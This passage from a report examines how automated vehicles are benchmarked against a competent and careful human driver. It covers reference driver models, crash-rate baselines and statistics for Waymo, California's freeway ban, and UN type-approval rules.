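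In a 2026 thesis, Olleja keeps the earlier conclusions about both models and recommends defining the start of a lane change by sideways speed as well as position. A model could then respond sooner to a fast cut-in without treating every small drift as a cut-in.

The JRC has continued to work with the FSM. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used it in track tests to grade cut-ins by difficulty and concluded that it was effective. Grading could help an authority choose a small number of tests that cover both easy and hard cases. But good grading doesn't resolve the complaint about early braking, because a model can rank cut-ins correctly even if it always brakes two seconds before a person would.

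### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with NIEON, a model of an always attentive driver whose name stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It differs from the CCDM mainly in how it determines when the driver responds. In the CCDM, the driver responds a fixed time after the other car crosses a fixed boundary. NIEON models a driver who has expectations about what other road users will do and responds as evidence against those expectations builds up. If the driver expects the car in the next lane to stay there, a slow drift is weak evidence that it won't, and the driver may take a second or more to be convinced. A sudden sideways move is strong evidence, so the driver responds sooner. Waymo's researchers call this a surprise-based model. Its reaction time changes with the urgency of the situation. Olleja and colleagues found that the CCDM lacks this feature, and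 they recommend considering the surprise-based approach for future benchmarks.

Waymo compared NIEON with its own software on fatal crashes that happened over ten years in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where its cars operated. Engineers reconstructed the crashes and put NIEON or Waymo's software in place of the driver who had been responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo first released the results in 2022, and SAE published them as *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026).

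| Result in 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

NIEON failed to prevent six of the 16 crashes but made five of them less severe. Waymo's software prevented two more crashes than NIEON, a difference that could easily be chance. The injury figures are more informative because they account for how severe each crash was. Waymo's software left 7% of the injury risk, compared with 16% for NIEON.

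The comparison covers only the response to a conflict that has already begun. In each simulation, NIEON starts from the same speed and position as Waymo's software. This is a sensible way to isolate reactions, but the comparison can't show whether a careful driver would have been in that position. If an automated car approached a blind junction too fast, NIEON would also arrive too fast, and if both crashed, the software would look no worse than an attentive human. A regulator who used NIEON would need another test to measure how often a system gets into conflicts.

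These results date from when Waymo had driven few miles without a human at the wheel. Its fleet has since covered enough driverless miles that researchers can judge how often its cars crash without relying on 16 simulated conflicts. Simulations remain useful for systems that haven't yet been on the road and for new versions of existing ones.

### How a simplified scenario changes the verdict

A simulation that left out something important could produce the wrong result even with a perfect reference driver. Regulation 157 describes a cut-in with a few numbers, including both cars' initial speeds, the gap and a sideways speed. The car cutting in holds its forward speed and moves across at a constant rate. Describing a scenario this way, which engineers call parameterising it, lets them create thousands of variations and estimate how common each one is, which they couldn't do with recordings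 alone.

In the earlier example, with a closing speed of 30 km/h, the CCDM avoided a collision by 0.1 m, assuming the other car kept its speed. If the other car instead braked gently, at 1 m/s², the CCDM would hit it at a closing speed of about 25 km/h, so assuming constant speed can make an unpreventable collision look preventable.

De Gelder and Op den Camp measured this effect with highD. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of the car ahead braking, and ran each at ten starting headways from 2 s down to 0.2 s. They shortened the headways because the original recordings contained no near-collisions. The crash counts below therefore show how the models compare, but not how often crashes would happen in real traffic. The counts come from the recorded movements, before any simplification.

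| Model | Crashes in 3,620 cut-ins | Crashes in 8,190 cut-outs | Crashes in 4,820 cases of braking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| CCDM | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| FSM | 387 | 23 | 15 |

The numbers in the last column are large because the tested versions of the direct rule and the CCDM didn't account for the deceleration of the car ahead, so they braked too late. The regulation gives the CCDM a separate trigger for that situation, so the CCDM's result there may reflect the tested version more than the regulation.

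The ranking can also depend on whether an authority counts collisions or close calls as failures. In cut-ins, the direct rule led to 349 collisions and the CCDM to 538. But if a TTC below 1 s counts as failure, the direct rule failed 2,249 times and the CCDM only 457.

De Gelder and Op den Camp then replaced each recorded movement with simplified versions and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. They used two measures. Recall is the share of real failures that the simplified version reproduces, and precision is the share of its failures that were real. The F1 score combines them:

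F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

If 100 recorded cut-ins end in failure, and the simplified versions reproduce 50 of those failures without adding any others, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

For cut-ins, adding the other car's average acceleration to the regulation's description improved the match. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made the match much worse, because the car behind had less time to react and the simulation produced failures that hadn't happened with the recorded movement. Descriptions in the regulation's style also missed many failures when the car ahead braked. They include only that car's starting speed, final speed and average deceleration, and a driver who brakes gently and then hard can have the same average as one who brakes evenly.

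The best results generally came from a statistical method that compresses the whole recorded movement into a few numbers, usually four or five for cut-ins. But these numbers have no obvious physical meaning, so an engineer can't directly specify a cut-in that is 10 km/h faster. Adding more numbers also makes it harder to estimate how common each combination is or to test them all. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify the description they choose, and that engineers also replay some real recordings without simplifying them.

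Simplifying the cut-in also hides one of the FSM's weaknesses, which is that it brakes early when the other car drifts harmlessly several seconds before cutting in. In the regulation's version, the other car moves steadily across from the start, so there is no earlier drift. The early braking would affect the verdict much more if an authority replayed real recordings.

### Adding steering

Both of the regulation's reference drivers can only brake, but a human driver might steer around the danger. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026), also at the JRC, extended one of the two models so it could change lanes to avoid a crash. The extended model gave a stricter benchmark, especially when the car behind was much faster than the car ahead.

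Speed difference matters because braking distance rises with the square of the closing speed, while the distance needed to steer clear rises only in proportion to it. Ignoring reaction times, a car that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second to move 2 m to the side. At a closing speed of 100 km/h, steering therefore takes about 28 m, while braking at 7.6 m/s² takes 51 m. At 30 km/h, steering takes 8.3 m and braking 4.6 m.

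Steering may prevent a crash that braking can't, but only if the next lane is empty. The simulation then has to include the traffic in that lane, and the regulator has to decide whether a careful driver would have checked the lane in time. Swerving can also turn a rear-end bump into a worse crash with somebody who wasn't involved.

### Learning a reference driver from data

All of these models follow hand-written rules. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026) proposes learning a reference driver from recordings instead. The paper calls this a driver foundation model, after the large AI models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. It objects that existing reference drivers handle only one to three vehicles at a time and consider only safety, while people also judge a car on comfort, travel time and energy use.

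The proposed model would use a collection of drone recordings that contained more than 7.5 million trajectories by January 2026. The recordings cover city streets, junctions, roundabouts, motorway slip roads, car parks and snowy roads. The model would take in these movements along with the type of vehicle, the weather and a question in ordinary language. It would produce a path a human might follow, the range of human behaviour in that situation, and an account of what had influenced the driver. A developer could check, for example, whether an automated car's braking fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles for human drivers.

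So far this is a design and a dataset, without a trained model or test results. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that a learned model could handle busy junctions better than one based on a few thresholds. But a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile includes nearly everyone, including people who tailgate, and doesn't show which of them drove carefully. Drone recordings also contain few emergencies to learn from and don't show where drivers are looking. A large neural network would also be harder for an authority to check than the FSM, whose formulas fit on two pages and whose code is public.

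A European project called i4Driving is taking a less radical approach by building a library of new and existing driver models. CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours* reports that the project's researchers have run simulator experiments with drivers of different ages and experience, in various lighting conditions and on urban and other roads. The project was still developing its methods in April 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *i4Driving CCAM project in the spotlight* (2026).

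With a library of different simulated drivers, an authority could replace the yes-or-no verdict with the percentage of drivers who avoided a crash. A crash after a cut-in that 95 of 100 simulated drivers avoided would be much harder to excuse than one that only five avoided. The authority would still have to choose the percentage at which a crash counts as preventable, and decide whether the hundred drivers should represent everyone on the road or only the careful ones. Researchers can use driving simulators to safely put people into emergencies that recordings rarely capture, but people who know they can't be hurt may not brake as they would on a real road. Any model built from those experiments would need to be checked against real near-crashes, a test the CCDM failed.

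## Comparing a fleet's crash rate with a human baseline

Once a fleet has driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, researchers can compare its crash rate with a human baseline, the rate at which people crash in comparable conditions. The calculation requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each group, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right figures for human drivers.

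### Deciding what counts as a crash

Companies that run automated cars in the United States have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Until NHTSA changed its rules in 2025, a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a reportable crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those.

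Dividing the fleet's and human drivers' crash totals by their miles would make an automated fleet look much worse than it is, because its total includes many very minor collisions. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

An analyst needs a type of crash that is recorded in roughly the same way for the fleet and for human drivers. The usual choices are crashes in which someone reports an injury, an airbag goes off, or someone is seriously hurt or killed. More serious crashes are less likely to go unrecorded, but they are rarer, so the fleet has to drive further before there are enough data for a useful comparison.

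Comparing only crashes that end in a tow can distort the results, because companies often tow an automated car for a broken sensor. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 reported crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents made up ten times as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers'. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing accidents remained.

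### Counting vehicles instead of crashes

If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's records give the second kind of rate, because they count every crash that one of its cars was in. The human baseline must therefore count crashed vehicles rather than crashes.

American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) lists five earlier studies that compared a fleet with human crashes per mile rather than crashed vehicles per mile, which makes people look much safer than they are.

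Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was properly parked or made no contact with anything, because police data don't count such vehicles either. This applies the same rule to automated and human-driven cars. But the comparison misses a crash if an automated car stops without warning and two cars behind it collide while avoiding it.

### Choosing the human miles

Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, used police records and official mileage estimates for 2022 to build baselines for the whole country and the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They kept only cars and light trucks on ordinary streets, since driverless taxis weren't yet carrying the public on freeways. Leaving out freeways raised the national rate of police-reported crashes by 19%, from 3.43 to 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles, and San Francisco's by 33%.

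The choice of city matters more. On ordinary streets, 1.21 vehicles per million miles were in a crash with a reported injury nationally, compared with 3.98 in San Francisco. A national baseline would make a company operating there look less safe relative to human drivers than it is, and would make one operating where crashes are rarer than average look safer than it is.

The next correction is for crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of non-fatal injury crashes. If the records contain the other 68%, dividing the recorded number by 0.68 gives the full number. Fatal crashes need no correction, so San Francisco's rate rises to 5.82, slightly less than if all crashes were divided by 0.68.

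For crashes that only damage property, the correction for unreported crashes is too uncertain to be much use. NHTSA estimates, from sources including surveys and insurance records, that 60% of these crashes go unreported, while an estimate from the SHRP 2 recordings is 84%. The reported number must therefore be multiplied by 2.5 or by 6.25, depending on the estimate used. The national rate for crashes of every severity is then 8.9 or 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles.

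Recordings can also supply the baseline directly. For Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, the University of Michigan, working with Cruise's owner General Motors and Virginia Tech, analysed 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving and found 64.9 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues' estimates for the same city are 10.5 and 17.6. Scanlon's team couldn't tell how minor a contact the Michigan team had counted as a crash, so the recordings may have caught crashes that nobody reports, or contacts that most people wouldn't call a crash.

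### Adjusting for where and when the fleet drives

A taxi fleet does more of its driving in busy districts than most drivers do. Suppose people crash 8 times per million miles in a city's centre and twice per million in its suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, the city's average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 crashes per million miles. A fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a baseline of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2.

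Waymo applies this method to much smaller areas, based on its study *Dynamic benchmarks*. The method can also adjust for time of day, since crash rates are generally higher late at night. But Waymo's current figures don't adjust for time, because the official mileage data are annual averages. If its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the baseline is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks.

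### The calculation for San Francisco

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 82.4 million miles without a driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 55 in total. The table compares this rate with several human baselines.

| Human miles used | Injury crashes that police recorded | With unreported crashes added |
|---|---|---|
| All American streets | 1.21 (Waymo has 45% fewer) | 1.76 (62% fewer) |
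| San Francisco's streets | 3.98 (83% fewer) | 5.82 (88% fewer) |
| Streets weighted by Waymo's driving | About 4.6 (85% fewer) | 6.71 (90% fewer) |

Waymo publishes the figure in the bottom right corner, and removing the under-reporting correction from that figure gives 4.6. The first row uses national data for 2022 and the second uses San Francisco county data for the same year, so the area and period differ slightly from Waymo's.

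The last step is to calculate an interval that allows for chance. If crashes happen independently, a count of 55 is consistent with a true average of about 41 to 72. That puts Waymo's rate between 0.50 and 0.87, which is 87% to 93% below its preferred baseline, or 28% to 58% below the uncorrected national one. The choice of baseline affects this comparison much more than chance does. The interval also doesn't account for error in the 32% figure, a national estimate that may be wrong for San Francisco.

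### How many miles are enough

For deaths, chance is the main problem. If a fleet kills people at an average rate of r per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is

e^(−rn)

If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet therefore needs about 3/r death-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than r. This is called the rule of three. At one death per 100 million miles, that is 300 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this calculation for automated cars using the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. It concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that a car was safe enough before it went on sale.

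One death raises the requirement from 300 million miles to 474 million, and two raise it to 630 million. Even a fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail the test. One twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

The required distance also depends on what the analyst counts. Scanlon and colleagues counted vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths. San Francisco's streets had 39.5 such vehicles per billion miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive only 76 million miles without a fatal crash.

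They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from the national baseline. The table gives these distances in millions of miles.

| Type of crash | Fleet crashes 10% as often as people | 50% as often | 75% as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.5 | 6.4 | 28 |
| Any injury, corrected | 3.5 | 15 | 66 |
| Serious injury or death | 56 | 240 | 1,065 |
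| Death | 340 | 1,451 | 6,429 |

A fleet that is much safer than human drivers is easier to distinguish from them than one that is only slightly safer. A regulator that wanted proof of a 25% reduction in fatal crashes would have to wait until the fleet had driven more than six billion miles.

Waymo states that it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. But at the 2022 human rates, about seven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the miles Waymo has driven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. If one or none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, so a separate count would be worth publishing.

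### What the studies of Waymo found

Waymo's researchers have repeated the comparison as the fleet has grown. At 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

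The 82% reduction in injury crashes that *Fortune* reported in November 2026 comes from Waymo's own safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human baseline of 3.77. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

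The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the human baseline. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But they had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Those crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, probably because a car waiting at a light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

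Insurance claims provide a different kind of evidence, one that doesn't depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Because liability claims depend partly on who was to blame, they are better evidence about crashes the cars caused than about all the crashes they were in.

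The IIHS study is the main independent reanalysis. It started with crash reports that several companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads under automated control, which left 736. It judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of these to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes in that 22%, over about 50 million miles.

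This was 68% below the human rate in the same places, with a range of roughly 59% to 75% if the only uncertainty is chance variation in Waymo's count. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. The results for individual cities agree less well.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
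|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | – |

Austin's 4% increase is based on few crashes. San Francisco is harder to explain, because it is Waymo's best result in one column and close to its worst in the other. The two columns measure different kinds of crashes over different periods, but gaps in the police records may also contribute to the difference. Scanlon and colleagues warn that some Californian police forces report only some of their damage-only crashes to the state, or none. In their data, 68% of the crashed vehicles that police recorded in San Francisco were in injury crashes, compared with 29% around Phoenix. If IIHS used the same records, its human crash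 rate for San Francisco could be much too low.

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities (0.52 to 0.86) than the human baseline does (1.95 to 6.71). Most of the difference between the 65% reduction in Los Angeles and the 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the baseline. Waymo's usual crash rate might be a better starting point for predicting its performance in a new city than the 82% reduction.

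### Other operators

Nobody can do the same calculation for most other companies, because NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the others combined. Without the mileage, these numbers don't show whether any of these companies is safer than Waymo or than human drivers.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) is an exception. It compares Uber drivers in San Francisco with supervised automated cars and with driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's, so a good record for one company's system is weak evidence about another's, even in the same city.

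Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Turns across another vehicle's path made up a share of driverless cars' crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes were counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The comparison covers every operator that reports to NHTSA, but it can't be used to tell whether driverless cars crash more often than human drivers, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

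Rear-end crashes come closer to measuring driving quality. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle in about 12 fairly serious crashes for every 100 in which another vehicle rear-ended them. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without the largest operator, the figure was 14, but the data were consistent with anything from 0 to 45. A fleet could also improve this ratio by braking so abruptly that other drivers hit its cars more often. Jang looked at how often the cars were already stationary when another vehicle hit them and found no sign of this.

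Selecting the driverless crashes from the federal files takes care because companies have filled in the driver-type field differently. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise used to enter a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might present the result as a study of the whole industry.

### How much the comparison could be wrong

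*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the baseline matches the fleet's roads and conditions. Researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, Swiss Re, several universities and elsewhere have tried to agree on what a valid study requires. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), short for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, makes 15 recommendations for studies that look back at a fleet's record.

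Researchers should match the crashes and miles they count for the automated fleet and for human drivers as closely as they can. Where doubt remains, they should test other assumptions or choose the one that makes the automated fleet look worse. They should describe the fleet and its limits, and be careful about using minor crashes to predict serious ones, which may have different causes. They should also report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal increases in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes cuts the crash rate by 50%, but going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

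Waymo's injury figure includes the estimate of unreported human crashes, so it isn't the most cautious possible. Without that estimate, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to its airbag and serious-injury figures. For Waymo's injury rate to equal the human rate, the overall human baseline would have to be more than five times too high, or nearly three times too high in Los Angeles, Waymo's weakest city on this measure. An error that large seems unlikely to come from matching roads or counting reports.

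A driverless car with no passengers has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved empty cars. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This correction is rough, because cars on paid trips may also drive on different roads from empty ones. It concerns how bad crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which they went off fell by just as much. Empty seats also can't explain why its cars injured so few pedestrians.

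Because Waymo's vehicles are newer than the average car on the road, Swiss Re also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 15% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the cars accounts for little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

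Waymo employees built the human baselines, chose the adjustments and counted the crashes. But the company publishes its crash list, its miles in each small area and the human data, so anyone can repeat the calculation. IIHS decided for itself which crashes to include and still found a large reduction, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which the company provides voluntarily.

The companies also write the descriptions of their crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore relied on the contact points for the rear-end figures. The same wording might also mislead a human reader.

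Waymo combines crashes from every version of its software. If a new version crashed twice as often and drove the last 20 million of the 271 million miles, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, too small a change to notice. Looking at those 20 million miles alone would show about 27 injury crashes instead of the expected 13, a clear warning. But the same miles would normally produce only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes, and a doubling to 0.4 would be undetectable. Waymo argues that its checks before each release cover this risk, so the case for the newest version's safety depends more on those checks than on the crash record.

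Shared software can also make the intervals too narrow. They are calculated as if crashes were independent, but a single software fault can cause several cars to crash in the same way.

### Waymo's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident on Interstate 280, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways.

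The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere; it had been available in five of the company's operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

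The 82% reduction cannot be used as a defence here, because it applies only to ordinary streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Its researchers have prepared human baselines for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues), but the fleet would need to drive many more freeway miles for a meaningful comparison.

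A good freeway crash rate wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because entering a closure without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. If a fleet did this 20 times a year and one entry in 200 injured a road worker, that would add one injury crash every ten years. This would hardly change the average for a fleet that had about 180 injury crashes in the miles Waymo has analysed.

A regulator could learn more by asking how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. Human drivers enter closures too, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone, and none of these studies measures how often. A human baseline would help show how unusual Waymo's failures were, but the department didn't need one to see that the cars were still entering closures after the company had tried to prevent it.

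## The human benchmark in United Nations and European rules

California's regulator could judge Waymo by its cars' record on public roads, but a new model has no such record when an authority decides whether it may go on sale. Under type approval, the system in Europe and Japan, an authority examines a model once, and the approval then covers every car built to that design. Under United Nations rules, these authorities judge an automated driving system (ADS) against the standard of a competent and careful human driver. The phrase has been in the rules since 2021, but it now has a larger role, and regulators are still working out how a manufacturer should show that a car meets the standard.

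### Regulation 157

The European Commission had earlier written guidelines for approving automated vehicles as exceptions to the ordinary rules. The guidelines prohibited automated vehicles from causing any foreseeable and preventable accident, and required them to behave predictably and carefully. Whether an accident counts as preventable depends on which driver is chosen as the benchmark.

UN Regulation 157 included the benchmark of a competent and careful human driver in 2021. The text reproduced by Lexploria sets numerical limits for some situations. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a headway of 1.6 seconds. Where the collision rules don't specify the conditions, the system must reduce the risk at least as far as a competent and careful human driver could.

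The human driver was therefore only a fallback benchmark, and only for a narrow kind of driving. According to UNECE, the original regulation allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this mostly means driving in motorway queues. A manufacturer has to meet the technical requirements, pass tests and let the authority audit its safety work, because tests alone can't cover such a complex system.

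The regulation's two model drivers serve only as guidance for deciding which crashes are preventable, and there are good reasons not to make them binding. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that they cover three types of motorway event, whereas the human-driver clause covers any risk of collision. The models also contradict each other. In the cut-in at a closing speed of 40 km/h, the competent and careful driver model (CCDM) crashed and the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) didn't, so they can't both define what a careful driver would do. Making the CCDM binding would also have written its slow reaction to fast cut-ins into law.

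### The level of safety in Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved two much broader sets of rules, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, and isn't limited to motorways. Its level-of-safety clause, as quoted in a British government consultation from the same month, requires "as a general concept" that the automated driving system's safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

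The new wording changes what a manufacturer might try to prove. Regulation 157 refers to what a careful driver could do about a particular risk, which suggests comparing the car with that driver one situation at a time. A "level of safety" could also mean a total across all driving. A fleet that injured few people overall could then pass even if it sometimes hit a stopped lorry, a crash that could fail it in a situation-by-situation comparison.

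Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a second requirement in the January 2026 draft, that the system be free from unreasonable safety risk. Manufacturers also have to show that it complies with traffic rules. But an authority still has to decide how many inexplicable crashes, if any, a good overall safety record can outweigh.

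### How a manufacturer makes its case

According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the safety case, the safety management system and in-service monitoring.

A safety case is a structured argument with evidence for each part. For cut-ins, it might go like this:

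1. The manufacturer claims that the car handles cut-ins at least as well as a competent and careful driver.
2. It argues that it has identified the cut-ins that could reasonably happen on the car's roads, and that the car avoids a collision in every one where a reference driver would.
3. As evidence, it provides the traffic recordings, the simulation results, and track tests showing that the simulated car brakes like the real one.

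An assessor can challenge any of these steps. The recordings may come only from straight motorways, as highD's do. The reference driver may react as slowly as the CCDM, or the simulated tyres may grip better than real ones. Any of these faults would weaken the claim, even if the manufacturer reported every simulation honestly. Under the new rules, simulators and other test environments therefore have to meet credibility criteria, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports.

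The safety management system is the company's process for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the ADS. Auditors examine the organisation as well as the car. They might ask who can stop a software release or how engineers check that a fix has worked. A good process should catch failures like that of Waymo, whose cars kept entering construction zones after the company had tried to prevent it.

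In-service monitoring requires manufacturers to keep measuring and reporting how their cars perform after approval. The cars must also store safety-relevant data. Test miles can't establish a death rate before approval, so the authority approves the car on other evidence and then learns from monitoring whether the argument for its safety was right. This arrangement works only if someone acts when that argument turns out to be wrong.

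Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same main parts. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the regulation's testing combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Each method makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. For example, a simulator can run thousands of dangerous cut-ins but can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to program.

### Whether Regulation 185 is in force

News reports described the June vote as the adoption of Regulation 185, but the regulation wasn't yet law in early December 2026. It falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and the treaty has a further stage after the vote before a regulation becomes law.

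The United Nations (2026) notified member governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. On 5 December, eight weeks of that period remained.

Unless enough governments object, Regulation 185 will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. It won't apply to governments that have objected, or that have accepted it but given notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027 as the start date. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which can't be right for Regulation 185.

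A successful objection looks unlikely because the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom all supported the rules. The United States also supported them, but it belongs to a different 1998 treaty, which covers Global Technical Regulation 26.

Under the 1998 treaty, by contrast, a global technical regulation is formally established once the forum votes for it, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. Each member is then expected to start its own process for putting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. The June vote therefore established Regulation 26 without making any car subject to it.

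### The guidance on the human-driver clause

Applying either regulation requires judgment, so the working groups have also written a guidance document. UNECE's May 2026 draft was meant to help people apply the rules without adding new obligations. Its paragraph on the competent and careful driver changed considerably over the summer.

On 31 May, the United Kingdom proposed new wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they had interpreted and applied the standard, taking account of national differences. They could use different approaches, including those based on a reference driver or on behaviour.

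The official summary of the July revision, also in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, keeps those points and goes further:

- The competent and careful driver is a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator".
- The right approach can depend on the manufacturer's safety concept, the structure of its argument and how it assesses safety.
- A manufacturer may combine approaches or use more than one, and nobody should presume that any single approach is better.
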